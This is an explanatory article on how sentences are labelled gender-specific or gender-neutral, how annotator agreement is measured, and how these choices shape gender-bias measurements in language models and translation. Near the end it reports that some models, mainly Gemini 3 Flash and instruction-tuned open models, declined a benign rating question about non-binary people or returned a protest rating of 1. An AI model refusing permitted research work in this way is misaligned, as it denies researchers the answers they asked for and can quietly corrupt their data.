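# Labelling sentences as gender-specific or gender-neutral, and how the labels affect measurements of gender bias

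## Why tests of gender bias need labelled sentences

Gender bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how the model treats people of different genders. For example, the model may make an engineer a man and a nurse a woman, or refer to a person of unspecified gender as "he" far more often than "she". Researchers measure this bias by giving a system texts and counting what it produces. Many ways of counting rely on someone having labelled sentences as gender-specific (or gendered), if they convey the gender of at least one person, or gender-neutral, if they convey nobody's gender.

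The sorting looks easy until one tries it. Which of these are gender-neutral?

- The nurse finished her shift.
- The nurse finished the shift.
- The patient is pregnant.

Someone who looks only for gendered pronouns will mark the first sentence as gendered and the other two as neutral. Someone who asks whether a reader can work out the person's gender will probably also mark the sentence about the pregnant patient, whom most readers take to be a woman, although some trans men and non-binary people get pregnant too. Someone who asks whether the sentence brings a gender to mind will also mark the one about the second nurse, because many people picture a nurse as a woman. Even the first sentence might not reveal the nurse's gender, because "her" could refer to a colleague the nurse was covering for.

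Published labelling schemes differ in similar ways. Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, count "pregnant" as a word that implies gender and "nurse" as a neutral one. Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, use only pronouns, so their rule would label the pregnant patient neutral. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, treat the "she" in "A nurse should ensure that she gets adequate rest" as generic, because it refers to any nurse and doesn't reveal a particular person's gender. These schemes are designed for different questions, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong, and the meaning of "neutral" depends on which question is being asked.

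### What the labels are for

Gender labels have three uses in bias tests. One is choosing the inputs. A tester can attribute gender in the output to the system only if the input doesn't specify a gender. If someone searches for "who was the king of ancient rome" and gets pages full of "he", the results aren't evidence of bias, because the query was about a man.

Rekabsaz and Schedl used labelled queries to test seven ranking models, the programs that decide which passages to show first for a search query. Their bias score was roughly the amount of male vocabulary ("he", "man") in the top passages minus the amount of female vocabulary, averaged over all queries. They started from the 3,924 real queries whose results leaned most strongly towards one gender, and asked crowd workers to label them. This produced 1,202 male queries, 742 female ones, 41 with other or multiple genders, and 1,765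 non-gendered ones. They tested the models only on the non-gendered queries. If they had included the rest, even a perfectly fair model would probably have scored as biased towards men, because there were 460 more male queries than female ones. All seven models still leaned male on the non-gendered queries, and queries about men can't explain that result.

An input labelled neutral can still influence the gender in a model's output. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues (2025) asked eight models in German for texts about an invented person, using two nouns that apply to anybody: "die Person", which is grammatically feminine, and "der Mensch", which is grammatically masculine. In three of the models, the character's gender matched the noun's grammatical gender in nearly 80% of the texts. In English, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found in *Measuring Bias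 or Measuring the Task* that models shift towards "they" and away from "he" when a prompt contains instructions and a mention of gender, as prompts in bias tests often do.

Researchers also use labels to sort and count models' outputs. Finkley and colleagues gave six models the opening of a story about a talking animal, left the animal's gender unstated, and collected 23,800 continuations. In 57.2% of them, the model called the animal "it" (very rarely "they") or repeated its name. The animal was masculine in 40.6% and feminine in 2.2%. A program sorted the continuations by working out which pronouns referred to the animal rather than to other characters or objects. To check the program, the researchers labelled 200 stories by hand. Its mean F1 score against their labels was 0.95. F1 combines the share of the program's answers that were right with the share of true cases it found, and a perfect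 score is 1.

With the same labels, a comparison of gender bias can reverse depending on whether it includes the neutral stories. An earlier survey asked 1,327 people to finish almost the same story as the models, set at a river, so a fair comparison uses only the models' river stories. The models made the animal masculine in 31.6% of these stories and people did so in 39.8% of theirs, so the models look less male-centred than people. If the neutral stories are excluded from both sets, the models look more male-centred, because about 92% of the animals given a gender in their stories were masculine, compared with about 75% in people's.

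Mistakes about which sentences are neutral can seriously affect measurements of bias, and some evidence suggests that sorting programs are least accurate at identifying these sentences. Gnadt and colleagues combined a count of gendered words with a language model's label, and marked a text "unknown" whenever the two disagreed. Two of the researchers labelled 240 texts by hand to check the combined method. It was right 95% of the time overall, but only 77% of the time when its answer was "unknown".

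Researchers also use hand-labelled sentences to test automatic classifiers, treating the human labels as the correct answers. In *Towards Fair Rankings*, Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers label 893 web passages as biased towards men, biased towards women, or neutral. They then asked several language models to label the same passages and counted how often each model's answer matched the human one.

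Translation research also uses labels as an answer key. The English sentence "I am a nurse" can leave the speaker's gender open, but an Italian translation has to use either *infermiere* (masculine) or *infermiera* (feminine). *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026) tagged English words for people as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, then checked how two systems translated them. A masculine form in the Italian is correct if the English word is tagged masculine and an error if it is tagged feminine. If the word is tagged ambiguous, a masculine form is acceptable in any single translation, but an imbalance between masculine and feminine forms across the whole set is a sign of bias. The system TowerInstruct produced 173 correct masculine forms, 8 incorrect ones and 215 for words tagged ambiguous, compared with only 35 feminine forms for words tagged ambiguous. Without the ambiguous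 tag, researchers could not separate those 215 masculine forms from the correct ones and the errors.

### Who labels, and how far they agree

The annotator, who assigns the labels, may be a student, a linguist, a crowd worker doing small paid tasks online, or a language model. Rescigno and colleagues relied on one trained linguist. Most projects ask several people and combine their answers, usually by majority vote, which produces the same label whether the annotators split two to one or all agree. Three workers labelled each of Rekabsaz and Schedl's queries, and the label that at least two of them chose was used. The researchers discarded the 174 queries on which all three workers differed. Mousavian and colleagues sent such cases to an expert instead.

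Labels made this way are reliable if repeating the labelling would give the same labels, and valid if they measure what they are supposed to measure. Labels can easily be reliable without being valid. Annotators told to mark only sentences containing "he" or "she" as gendered will agree almost perfectly. But they will also label "The patient is pregnant" neutral, so their labels are no use for finding out whether readers can tell the patient's gender.

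Reliability is the easier of the two to put a number on. The obvious number is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label, but this goes wrong when one label dominates. Suppose 95% of the sentences in a dataset are neutral. Two annotators who never read a word, and who each write "neutral" on a random 95% of the sentences, will still agree on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

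kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two annotators would reach if each assigned labels at their usual rates without reading the sentences. The numerator is the annotators' actual agreement minus chance agreement, and the denominator is the largest value that difference could take. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

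BUG, a corpus of about 108,000 English sentences, makes a good worked example. Levy, Lazar and Stanovsky (2021), in *Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation*, built it by searching Wikipedia and medical research papers for sentences in which a gendered pronoun seems to refer to somebody with a named occupation. Human checkers then judged whether the gender that the software had assigned to that person fitted their own reading. In a test of agreement, two annotators went through the same 200 sentences and agreed on 95.5% of them, which is 191 sentences. Yet kappa was only 0.73. Rearranging the formula recovers the chance agreement:

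chance agreement = (0.955 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.225 / 0.27 ≈ 0.83

Two people labelling at random, but using each label as often as the annotators did, would have agreed on about 83% of the sentences. The annotators agreed on 95.5%, a little over 12 percentage points more, which is 73% of the 17-point improvement possible. With two possible labels, chance agreement is this high when both annotators choose the more common label about nine times in ten. The 95.5% figure is correct, but most of that agreement is expected by chance because one label is much more common than the other.

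The same correction matters when one of the annotators is a machine. Of Mousavian and colleagues' 893 passages, 636 are neutral, so a program that labelled every passage "neutral" would score 71%. Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, scored just under 72% with three examples in its prompt, but its kappa against the human labels was 0.07. The best model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one example in its prompt, scored 82%, about ten points higher than Mixtral, and its kappa was 0.57.

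Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. For three or more, researchers often use Fleiss's kappa, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' pooled labels. Mousavian and colleagues had three workers label each passage, and the workers' Fleiss's kappa was 0.575, which is "moderate" by the usual convention. Labels with this level of agreement are a rather unreliable standard for scoring models, so small differences between the models' scores should be interpreted with care.

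Ranking datasets by such numbers doesn't work. In *MISO-BR* (Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti, 2026), three annotators labelled 816 Brazilian social media posts as misogynistic or not. Their observed agreement was 89.5%, clearly lower than BUG's, but their kappa was higher, at 0.79. It was higher because the two labels were close to evenly balanced, so chance agreement was only about 50% and there was far more room to exceed it.

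Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary about AI harms, kappa was exactly zero on some subsets where the two annotators mostly agreed, because one of them had picked the most common label every time. If one person labels all 100 sentences neutral and the other labels 95 of them neutral, observed and chance agreement are both 95%, so kappa is zero. A sample like this can't show whether the annotators were able to tell the labels apart, so a kappa of zero doesn't mean they were guessing.

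Nobody observes chance agreement directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out, it is calculated from a model of how people would label if they weren't really agreeing, and other models are available. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, assumes much less chance agreement when one label is far more common than the others. For the BUG annotators it would be about 0.95 instead of 0.73, assuming there were two labels and the annotators used each about as often as one another. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the statistic in advance and publishing it with the raw agreement and the share of each label. That seems right, since readers can then see where a surprising kappa came from.

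High agreement between annotators doesn't show that their labels are valid, whichever statistic is used to measure it. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, warns that annotators can agree strongly because their guidelines are oversimplified or biased. In Doughman and Khreich's study, nine graduate-level annotators labelled 700 sentences for generic pronouns and reached 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa. The researchers concluded that their data were "clear and unambiguous". But most of the annotators already knew the researchers' own classification of gender bias, and all of them worked from the same ten or so examples. Their agreement is decent evidence that they had learned the same rule, but it doesn't show whether a generic "she" ought to count as bias.

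Low agreement can come from ambiguous sentences as well as from careless work. The BUG annotators disagreed mostly about sentences that have two readings. In one, a woman called Charlotte reports that "the child had been taken from her tent by a dingo". One annotator took "her" to mean the child and the other took it to mean Charlotte, and English grammar allows both.

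## The words and facts that tell a reader someone's gender

Readers can learn a person's gender from a pronoun, a noun, a word ending or a name, or from a fact about the person's body or life. When annotators disagree about whether a sentence is neutral, it is often because they count different cues. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé III, 2019) uses a classification from linguistics that helps to separate these cues. It distinguishes grammatical, lexical, referential and social gender.

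### Four kinds of gender

Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes and makes other words agree with them. In Italian, a woman says "Sono stanca" ("I'm tired") and a man says "Sono stanco", and the last letter is the only cue to the speaker's gender. A noun's class doesn't always match the person's gender. German "die Person", for example, is feminine even when the person is a man. A Russian sentence can even mark the same person as both masculine and feminine. Ackerman (2019), in *Syntactic and cognitive issues in investigating gendered coreference*, discusses "Zubnoj vrach prishla" ("The dentist came"). The adjective "zubnoj" is masculine because the noun "vrach" (doctor) is masculine, while the verb "prishla" is feminine because this dentist is a woman. English is usually described as having no grammatical gender, so its readers depend on other cues.

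Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning. "Every nun keeps a diary" isn't about a particular nun, and only the word "nun", which means a woman, indicates gender. Dictionaries record lexical gender, and the program in *Inferring Gender* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) looks it up there. It searches a noun's first few definitions for words such as "woman", "man", "wife" and "husband", and assigns the noun whichever gender appears more often. This method should label "nurse" neutral, even though most nurses are women, because being a woman is not part of the word's meaning. The program correctly labelled 84% of a sample of nouns from Wikipedia.

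Referential gender is the gender a text gives to a particular person. In "She left early", the pronoun is the only cue to the person's gender. A noun can have referential gender in one sentence but not in another. "The policeman waved us through" refers to one officer, presumably a man, but "Every policeman needs a holiday" doesn't refer to anyone in particular.

Social gender covers the roles and traits that a society expects of women and men. Cao and Daumé III give the example "My cousin is a librarian". Many people who hear it will assume the cousin is a woman, although neither "cousin" nor "librarian" specifies a gender.

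Ackerman distinguishes conceptual gender from biosocial gender. Conceptual gender is the gender a reader infers, from whatever evidence, and uses to classify someone. Biosocial gender belongs to the person and includes body, upbringing, appearance and identity. The two can differ, and the cues a reader relies on can conflict. In Ackerman's sentence "At the Halloween party, the cowgirl left his lasso in the kitchen", the noun is feminine and the pronoun masculine, and most readers will resolve the conflict by imagining a man in costume. Some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" at home. For such reasons, Cao and Daumé III avoid inferring people's gender from pronouns. They found that of 27 language-technology papers in their sample that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, only three distinguished between them.

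### Inferring gender from a name

Cao and Daumé III use some nearly identical sentences to show how much annotators rely on names to infer gender. Given "John and Mary visited her mother", most annotators will decide that "her" means Mary. They infer a gender from each name and match it to the pronoun, although the grammar also allows "her" to mean John or some other woman from an earlier sentence. In "Sue and Mary visited her mother", the names don't settle whose mother it is, since both suggest a woman. Annotators who don't know Chinese and Indian names can't use this method on "Liang and Aditya visited her mother". Knowing the names helps only partly, because Chinese given names in Roman letters seldom indicate gender strongly.

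Other cues can replace the names. In "My brother and niece visited her mother", it is easy to tell who "her" refers to because "brother" and "niece" have lexical gender. In "The nurse and the actor visited her mother", annotators have little beyond stereotypes to go on, and Cao and Daumé III expect this sentence to be the least clear of all.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which crowd workers read Wikipedia passages, each containing a pronoun and two names, and chose the name that the pronoun referred to. Different versions of the passages hid different cues. The researchers changed "she" to "they" or a newer pronoun such as "ze", changed "sister" to "sibling", removed titles such as "Mrs.", and replaced full names with an initial and a random surname. Hiding gendered pronouns sharply reduced the workers' accuracy, and hiding names also affected it. Hiding nouns such as "sister"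 made no significant difference. Neither did hiding titles, but only 3% of the passages had a title, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect.

Once the pronouns were neutral, the workers were no less accurate when all the other cues were hidden too. We would expect this if they had been inferring gender from names and matching it to "he" or "she". The result doesn't show that they would label "Mary visited a friend" as gendered, because nobody asked them to label sentences that way.

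Whether a scheme counts names as gendered can affect many labels. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, searched English sentences from the European Parliament that had translations into French, German or Spanish. About 3.6% of the sentences contained "he", "she" or a related form. The search for names matched 19% to 33% of the sentences, but the matches included countries and organisations. A hand check suggests that only about 7% to 9% of the sentences named a person. At most 2.4% had both a match for a name and a gendered pronoun. So if most of those personal names suggest a gender to readers, a scheme that counts names would find roughly twice as many gendered sentences as one that counts only pronouns.

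### Where strict and inferential readings part

Under a strict reading, a cue counts only if the wording itself specifies a gender, through a pronoun, a word that means a woman or a man, or a grammatical ending. An inferential reading also includes anything about gender that an ordinary reader could work out from the sentence. The two readings lead to the same label for most sentences with "he" or "she", but often to different labels for other sentences.

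The sentence "Andrea signed the lease" is neutral on a strict reading, but on an inferential reading its label depends on the reader, since Andrea is usually a woman's name in English and a man's in Italian. Surnames also make inference harder, because "James" can be either a first name or a surname. The inference is least reliable for trans and non-binary people, some of whom deliberately choose names without a gendered association, as Saunders and Olsen point out. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024), a critique of guessing gender or race from names, has three trans authors, and the usual guessing methods would probably fail on their names.

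Readers can infer a famous person's gender from what they know about the person as well as from the name. Someone who reads "Taylor Lautner signed the lease" may recognise the actor, who is a man, but his wife is also named Taylor Lautner. Given "Dana Zzyym joined the Navy", many readers would guess a woman from the first name, but those who have heard of Zzyym will know that they were the first US veteran to seek a passport with a non-binary gender marker. The strict answer is "neutral" for both sentences, while the inferential answer depends on the reader's knowledge, which can be out of date if the person has since transitioned.

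Garg, Gheini and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Gender Alternatives in Machine Translation*, chose the strict rule. They told their annotators to go by grammatical context and ignore outside knowledge and the usual associations of names. This suits their translation system, which offers both a masculine and a feminine version when the English leaves someone's gender open, because a user called Andrea would presumably rather choose a form than have the system guess.

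Facts about bodies allow much stronger inferences than most names do. A strict reader will label "The patient had prostate surgery" neutral, like the sentence about the pregnant patient, while an inferential reader will assume the patient is a man. That assumption is right in the great majority of cases, but it is wrong for trans women and some non-binary people, just as assuming that a pregnant patient is a woman is wrong for trans men.

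An inferential scheme therefore needs a threshold for how sure the reader must be. Word counts can't set that threshold. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) lists "pregnant" and "blonde" among the adjectives most over-represented in Wikipedia's biographies of women, but only "pregnant" would make most readers nearly certain that the person described is a woman.

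In sentences about relatives, it can be unclear whose gender the label describes. "The engineer phoned his mother" shows that the mother is a woman and, if "his" refers to the engineer, that the engineer is a man. On a strict reading, "The engineer phoned the client's mother" shows only the mother's gender, though a reader who draws inferences might assume from the job that the engineer is a man. Both sentences are gendered if the label covers everyone in them, but a tester could still use the second to find out which gender a model gives to engineers.

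Garg and colleagues avoid the problem by labelling each person separately. In one of their sentences, a lawyer fights to keep "his child", who is a gangster, safe from a judge. The annotators mark the lawyer as masculine because of "his", and mark the child and the judge as ambiguous.

Even a pronoun can be wrong about a person's gender. If a writer calls a trans woman "he", a strict annotator will label her masculine, which matches the text but not her gender. Cao and Daumé III found this problem in a collection of 95 documents, many of them about trans and non-binary people. They marked such mistaken references separately, but few schemes have a label for them.

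A group can include people of several genders. "The men and women of the crew voted" is gendered on either reading, but it doesn't lean towards men or women, and it may misdescribe a crew with non-binary members. Rekabsaz and Schedl used a separate label for cases with other or multiple genders, so these at least don't count as male or female. "The child's parents came to dinner" is neutral on a strict reading. An inferential reader may picture a mother and a father, and will be wrong if the parents are two women or one is non-binary.

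Singular "they" has at least three uses, and they need different answers:

- "Someone left their umbrella." The writer doesn't know who it was, and both readings give "neutral".
- "My dentist said they were running late." The writer probably knows the dentist's gender and hasn't mentioned it. Both readings will usually give "neutral" again.
- "Dana Zzyym said they had joined the Navy." Here "they" is the pronoun Zzyym uses. A strict reader who looks only for masculine and feminine words will say "neutral", while an inferential reader may conclude that Zzyym is non-binary.

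The inference in the last sentence is fairly weak without other information, because writers also use "they" to avoid disclosing someone's gender, and because a pronoun doesn't determine someone's gender identity. But a scheme that always treats "they" as neutral cannot record that a text has identified someone as non-binary. Pronouns such as "ze" and "xey" are easier for a human reader to interpret, since writers seldom use them for a person of unknown gender. The five programs that Cao and Daumé III tested, all now old, recognised at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she" as pronouns referring to someone, but only about 13% of the uses of these newer pronouns.

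### Generic masculines

English writers have long used "he" and "man" for people in general. Garg and colleagues give an example in the style of legal writing: "A judge must certify that he has familiarized himself with..." An annotator who goes by the pronoun will label the judge masculine, while one who asks whom the rule applies to will label the judge neutral, since the rule presumably binds judges of any gender. Asking whom the rule applies to doesn't settle the label, because the writer may have followed an old convention or may have assumed that judges are men, and one sentence seldom shows which.

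A system translating into Spanish needs to offer only *el juez* if the judge is masculine, but should also offer *la jueza* if the judge's gender is ambiguous. Garg and colleagues gave their annotators no specific guidance on this kind of pronoun, so two annotators could both follow the instructions and still disagree. Doughman and Khreich did have a rule for the generic "she" in their sentence about nurses.

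Garg and colleagues told annotators not to mark people as masculine solely because of a generic noun such as "actor" or "sportsmen". "Actor" is easier to treat as generic than "sportsmen". Bartl and Leavy left it out of their test list because people now use it for women as well as men, although Cao and Daumé III note that it still has masculine lexical gender in some varieties of English.

Words ending in "-man" are more contentious. WordNet, a large lexical database, defines a businessman as "a person engaged in commercial or industrial business". Bartl and Leavy overrode that definition and counted the word as masculine. They argued that "businesswoman" and "businessperson" are now common, so a writer who chooses "businessman" is probably describing a man. The same argument seems to apply to "sportsmen", since "sportswomen" is also common, but Garg and colleagues treat "sportsmen" as generic.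 The argument is weaker for older texts, because a writer in 1920 had fewer alternatives.

A more laborious solution is to sort each use by its meaning. Liu, Dubossarsky and Ahnert (2026), in *Crossing the Gender Binary*, did this for "man" and "men" in science fiction and general fiction, mostly from the twentieth century. They wanted to know which words a language model would put in place of "man", "woman" or "person", and uses of "man" for all humanity would have made the comparison less clear. They had three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-chat and Llama 3.3 70B, label the sense of the word in 4,928 sentences. Each model labelled every sentence five times. The researchers took each model's most frequent answer, used the majority answer across the three models as the label, and removed the uses labelled generic.

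As a check, two people independently labelled 100 of the sentences. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the human and machine labels agreed or how many uses they removed, so it is hard to tell how well the sorting worked. Some of their published examples suggest that generic uses got through. "There's a limit to what one man can do" and "the shavings of other men's minds" were still in the data after the removal, though both would make sense about people of any gender. A stricter filter would have caught them, but it might also have removed sentences about one particular man, since a speaker who remarks on limits in this way is often talking about himself.

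### The person spoken about, spoken to and speaking

Most of these examples concern the person a sentence is about. Sentences also have a speaker or writer, and many address someone. Dinan and colleagues separately label the gender of the person spoken *about*, the person spoken *to*, and the person someone is speaking *as*. If names count as cues, the person spoken to in their example "Hey, John, I'm Jane!" is masculine and the speaker is feminine.

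Labelling each person in a sentence separately can preserve sentences that a search for gendered words would discard. "Thank you, madam, the doctor will see you now" is feminine for the person spoken to and neutral for the doctor. The search would discard it because of "madam". A tester could still use it to check whether a model makes the doctor a man, although "madam" might influence the model.

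Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier for each role and tested all of them on sentences that crowd workers had written to fit a given gender in a given role. The classifier trained on speakers identified the speaker's gender 78% of the time, but its accuracy for the person spoken about was 47%, below the 50% expected by chance. The classifier trained on people spoken about scored 70% on that role, 68% on speakers and 44% on people spoken to. These results suggest that the features of a text that indicate gender differ partly by role. Some of the gap probably comes from differences in the training data, since much of the text for people spoken about came from Wikipedia, while much of the text for speakers came from Yelp reviews.

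Languages differ most visibly in whether they mark the speaker's gender. An English speaker can say "I am emotional" without revealing their gender, but in Slovak a man says "Som emotívny" and a woman says "Som emotívna".

### Languages that mark gender in the grammar

Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, built a set of first-person sentences like these in English and 29 other European languages, for testing whether models associate men and women with stereotypes. The languages mark gender in different places:

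| Where the language marks a person's gender | Languages |
|---|---|
| Nowhere in the grammar | Estonian, Finnish, Hungarian, Turkish |
| Pronouns only | Danish, Dutch, English, Irish, Norwegian, Swedish |
| Nouns, and usually adjectives and pronouns, but not verbs | French, Galician, German, Greek, Portuguese, Romanian, Spanish |
| Nouns, adjectives, pronouns and verbs | Bulgarian, Catalan, Croatian, Czech, Italian, Latvian, Lithuanian, Maltese, Polish, Russian, Slovak, Slovenian, Ukrainian |

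A language that marks gender doesn't mark it in every sentence. In Italian, "I gave up easily" uses *mi sono arreso* if the speaker is a man and *mi sono arresa* if the speaker is a woman, but "I started my own company when I was 18" is the same for everyone.

Rowe and colleagues used this to label the sentences automatically. They put every English sentence into two frames, "The man said..." and "The woman said...", and used Google Translate to translate both into each of the 20 languages that mark gender beyond pronouns. If the sentence inside the frames was the same in both translations, they labelled it neutral. If the two versions differed by no more than two letters in a single word, they kept them as a masculine and a feminine sentence. They discarded any pair that differed by more.

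Professional translators then checked 100 sentences in each of the 29 languages and agreed with the automatic label (neutral, masculine or feminine) for 95.9% of them. Agreement was 94.5% in the 20 languages with more gender marking, which is the more informative figure because almost every sentence in the other nine is neutral. A second translator repeated the check in 15 languages, and agreement between the two translators averaged a kappa of 0.81.

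That is high agreement for labels of this kind, and grammatical marking is a large part of the reason. An ending is visible on the page, and the speaker has to choose one, so annotators don't have to rely on what they know about names or estimate how likely a nurse is to be a woman. The task was also easier because each sentence had only one relevant person, the speaker, and the automatic filter had already removed the more complicated pairs. The instructions also told translators to consider only whether the grammar had to indicate a man or a woman, and to ignore whether the content sounded more like a man or a woman. Under that rule, "Ik ben emotioneel", the Dutch for "I am emotional", is neutral even if the translator imagines a woman saying it. The translators' agreement is therefore good evidence about the grammar of the sentences, but not about what readers would infer from them.

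Translators disagreed much more in some languages than in others. Greek and Ukrainian each had 12 disputed sentences out of 100, together nearly half of all the disputes in the 15 languages. Rowe and colleagues had expected no gendered sentences in Dutch or Swedish, but translators marked a few because of individual nouns. Dutch has *vriend* for a male friend and *vriendin* for a female one, so a noun can convey gender even where adjectives and verbs never do. The two translators differed on only two Dutch sentences and one Swedish one, but kappa was only about 0.5 in both languages because gendered labels were so rare.

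## Sentences that suggest a gender without stating one

Take the sentence "The new neighbour has a chiseled jawline." It has no pronoun, name or gendered noun, and a woman can have a chiseled jawline, but many readers will probably picture a man. Someone who says that this sentence carries gender information could mean any of three things:

- **The sentence entails a gender.** It can't be true unless the person has that gender. "My neighbour is a nun" entails that the neighbour is a woman. The jawline sentence entails nothing about gender.
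- **Readers associate the sentence with a gender.** The way to find out is to ask them, and the association can be weak or strong.
- **The words co-occur with gendered words in a corpus, a large collection of texts.** The way to find out is to count. "Jawline" may appear near "he" more often than near "she", whatever readers think of it.

One of these can be true without the others. In a corpus of reports on men's football, "Saturday" would appear near "he" far more often than near "she", but readers would not think that "The shop opens on Saturday" is about men. Association is also weaker than inference, because someone can associate jawlines with men without concluding anything about the neighbour's gender.

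### How readers rate physical descriptions

A system that describes photographs for blind users can't know the gender of the people in them. Researchers in fairness and accessibility have therefore recommended that such systems describe what is visible, such as "short hair", and avoid words like "man" or "she". *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tests whether readers find these descriptions neutral.

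The researchers collected 316 descriptions and called the dataset GAPA. Of these, 170 came from two language models, 50 from people looking at pictures of faces, and 96 from six popular novels, including the first *Harry Potter* and *Twilight*. The researchers then asked 304 people in the US to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it is that someone would say a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given attribute. Each participant rated a given attribute for only one of the three, so nobody compared the genders directly. This produced 14,706 ratings, or about 16 for each pairing of an attribute with a gender.

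For 53% of the attributes, participants gave significantly higher ratings to one gender than to the others. In the clearest cases, the ratings for women and men were at opposite ends, with non-binary people in between. Non-binary people received the highest rating on the fewest attributes, and the differences for those attributes were less often significant. Across the dataset, the average rating was 4.50 for women, 4.29 for men and 3.98 for non-binary people.

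Wan and colleagues tested each attribute at the usual 5% level and report no correction for running so many tests. If none of the 316 attributes were linked to gender, about 16 would still pass by chance. About 167 passed, so chance should account for at most about a tenth of them, assuming one test per attribute. The main result is therefore safe, but the result for any particular attribute is less certain.

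The other 47% of attributes aren't necessarily neutral. With about 16 ratings for each gender, and ratings this spread out, two averages would need to differ by roughly a full point on the scale to be significant, so smaller differences could easily go undetected.

The 53% also depends on where the descriptions came from, so it is not an estimate of how many descriptions in ordinary writing suggest a gender. The people who looked at faces had to list features that made them associate the face with a gender, or that seemed unusual for that gender, so their descriptions were bound to be more gendered than most. In these descriptions, attributes that people rated as more expected for men tended to get lower ratings for women (a correlation of −0.61). In the descriptions from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (a correlation of 0.27).

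The researchers asked what someone would say because they wanted associations that people know of, whether or not they endorse them. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers may also reflect how common people think an attribute is. Participants didn't have to guess the gender of a person with a chiseled jawline, so the ratings don't measure how many readers would label the sentence about the neighbour as gendered. Participants also saw each description alone, and a surrounding story could strengthen or cancel the association.

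Participants agreed most about women, less about men and least about non-binary people. This may be because Americans share fewer ideas about what a non-binary person looks like. The lower agreement makes a neutral label harder to justify for non-binary people than for women or men, because a low or uncertain average could hide several different associations.

The researchers also trained a model to predict the ratings, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings not used in training. They applied the model to descriptions of characters in 100 works of fiction from before 1923, after removing the pronouns so that "his narrow jaw" became "a narrow jaw". On average, the descriptions still scored higher for the character's own gender than for the other. These averages reflect how a present-day American might rate the descriptions, but they do suggest that deleting pronouns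 from a text leaves some gender information behind.

### How language models rate the same descriptions

Wan and colleagues asked 16 language models the same question and compared their answers with the average human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest, with an average correlation of 0.67 across the three genders. GPT-OSS-20B was furthest, at 0.17, and its ratings for non-binary people had almost no relation to the human ones.

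A model can hardly match an average that is itself noisy, so the researchers compared these correlations with how closely a typical participant's ratings followed the average of everyone else's. The models generally did about as well as a typical participant or better for women and non-binary people, but less well for men. GPT-4o, an older model, had correlations of 0.74 for women, 0.63 for men and 0.57 for non-binary people. The 0.57 is a better result than it looks, because people also agreed least about non-binary people.

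Models used the middle of the scale, from 3 to 5, more than people did, and seldom chose 6 or 7. Replacing human raters with models would therefore make descriptions seem more neutral than people find them. Training models to follow instructions brought their ratings numerically closer to human ratings, but did not consistently improve their ranking of the attributes.

Some models also declined to answer, mostly when the question was about a non-binary person. One reply was that "non-binary people can have any eye shape, just like anyone else", which is true but doesn't answer a question about what people tend to say. Nearly all the refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow instructions. Some refusals included the lowest rating, 1, as an objection. A researcher who collected only the numbers would record this as a judgement that nobody would say such a thing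 about a non-binary person.

### Whether writing sounds masculine or feminine

People can also associate a gender with a text's style. Chen, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *Feels Feminine to Me*, collected 510 short English texts from social media, blogs and a set of five-sentence stories. They had 130 people in the US rate the style of the texts on a five-point scale from very feminine through neutral to very masculine, with ten ratings per text. They did not ask for the author's gender, since a man can write in a style that readers find feminine.

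Of the 5,100 ratings, 1,865 were feminine, 1,818 masculine and 1,417 neutral. Annotators thus judged that a text's style leaned one way in 72% of ratings, but they often disagreed about which way. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.22 overall and 0.31 among the ratings that annotators were most confident about. On average, two annotators chose the same point on the scale for 27.5% of the texts, compared with about 22% expected by chance, given how often they used each point.

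Annotators were still fairly confident, averaging 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 4. The guidelines included typical features and examples of each style, because people in the pilot rounds found the task confusing. This help may have influenced some ratings, but it didn't produce a shared standard.

Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' own inconsistency. Ten of them rated texts again six months later, and their agreement with their earlier ratings averaged 0.51 on a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Ratings also differed somewhat by the annotator's gender, with women tending to give more feminine ratings and men and non-binary people more masculine ones. This gap widened when annotators were confident. But annotators' characteristics explained much less of the variation than differences between the texts and between individual annotators did.

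Chen and colleagues then looked for features of a text that predicted agreement. Annotators agreed more about texts with calm vocabulary and with words that introduce subordinate clauses, such as "if", which are common in formal or instructional writing. They agreed less about texts that mentioned times or used words expressing strong trust, such as "faith". For a passage explaining why camels have two layers of eyelids, 49% of annotator pairs chose the same rating, compared with 13% for a diary-like passage by someone who woke at 3:00 am.

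Together, the features explained only 11.5% of the variation in agreement. The researchers also didn't separate agreement on "neutral" from agreement on the other ratings. Annotators may agree about dry, factual texts because most annotators find such texts neutral. If so, we can learn little from the features about when people agree that a text sounds masculine or feminine.

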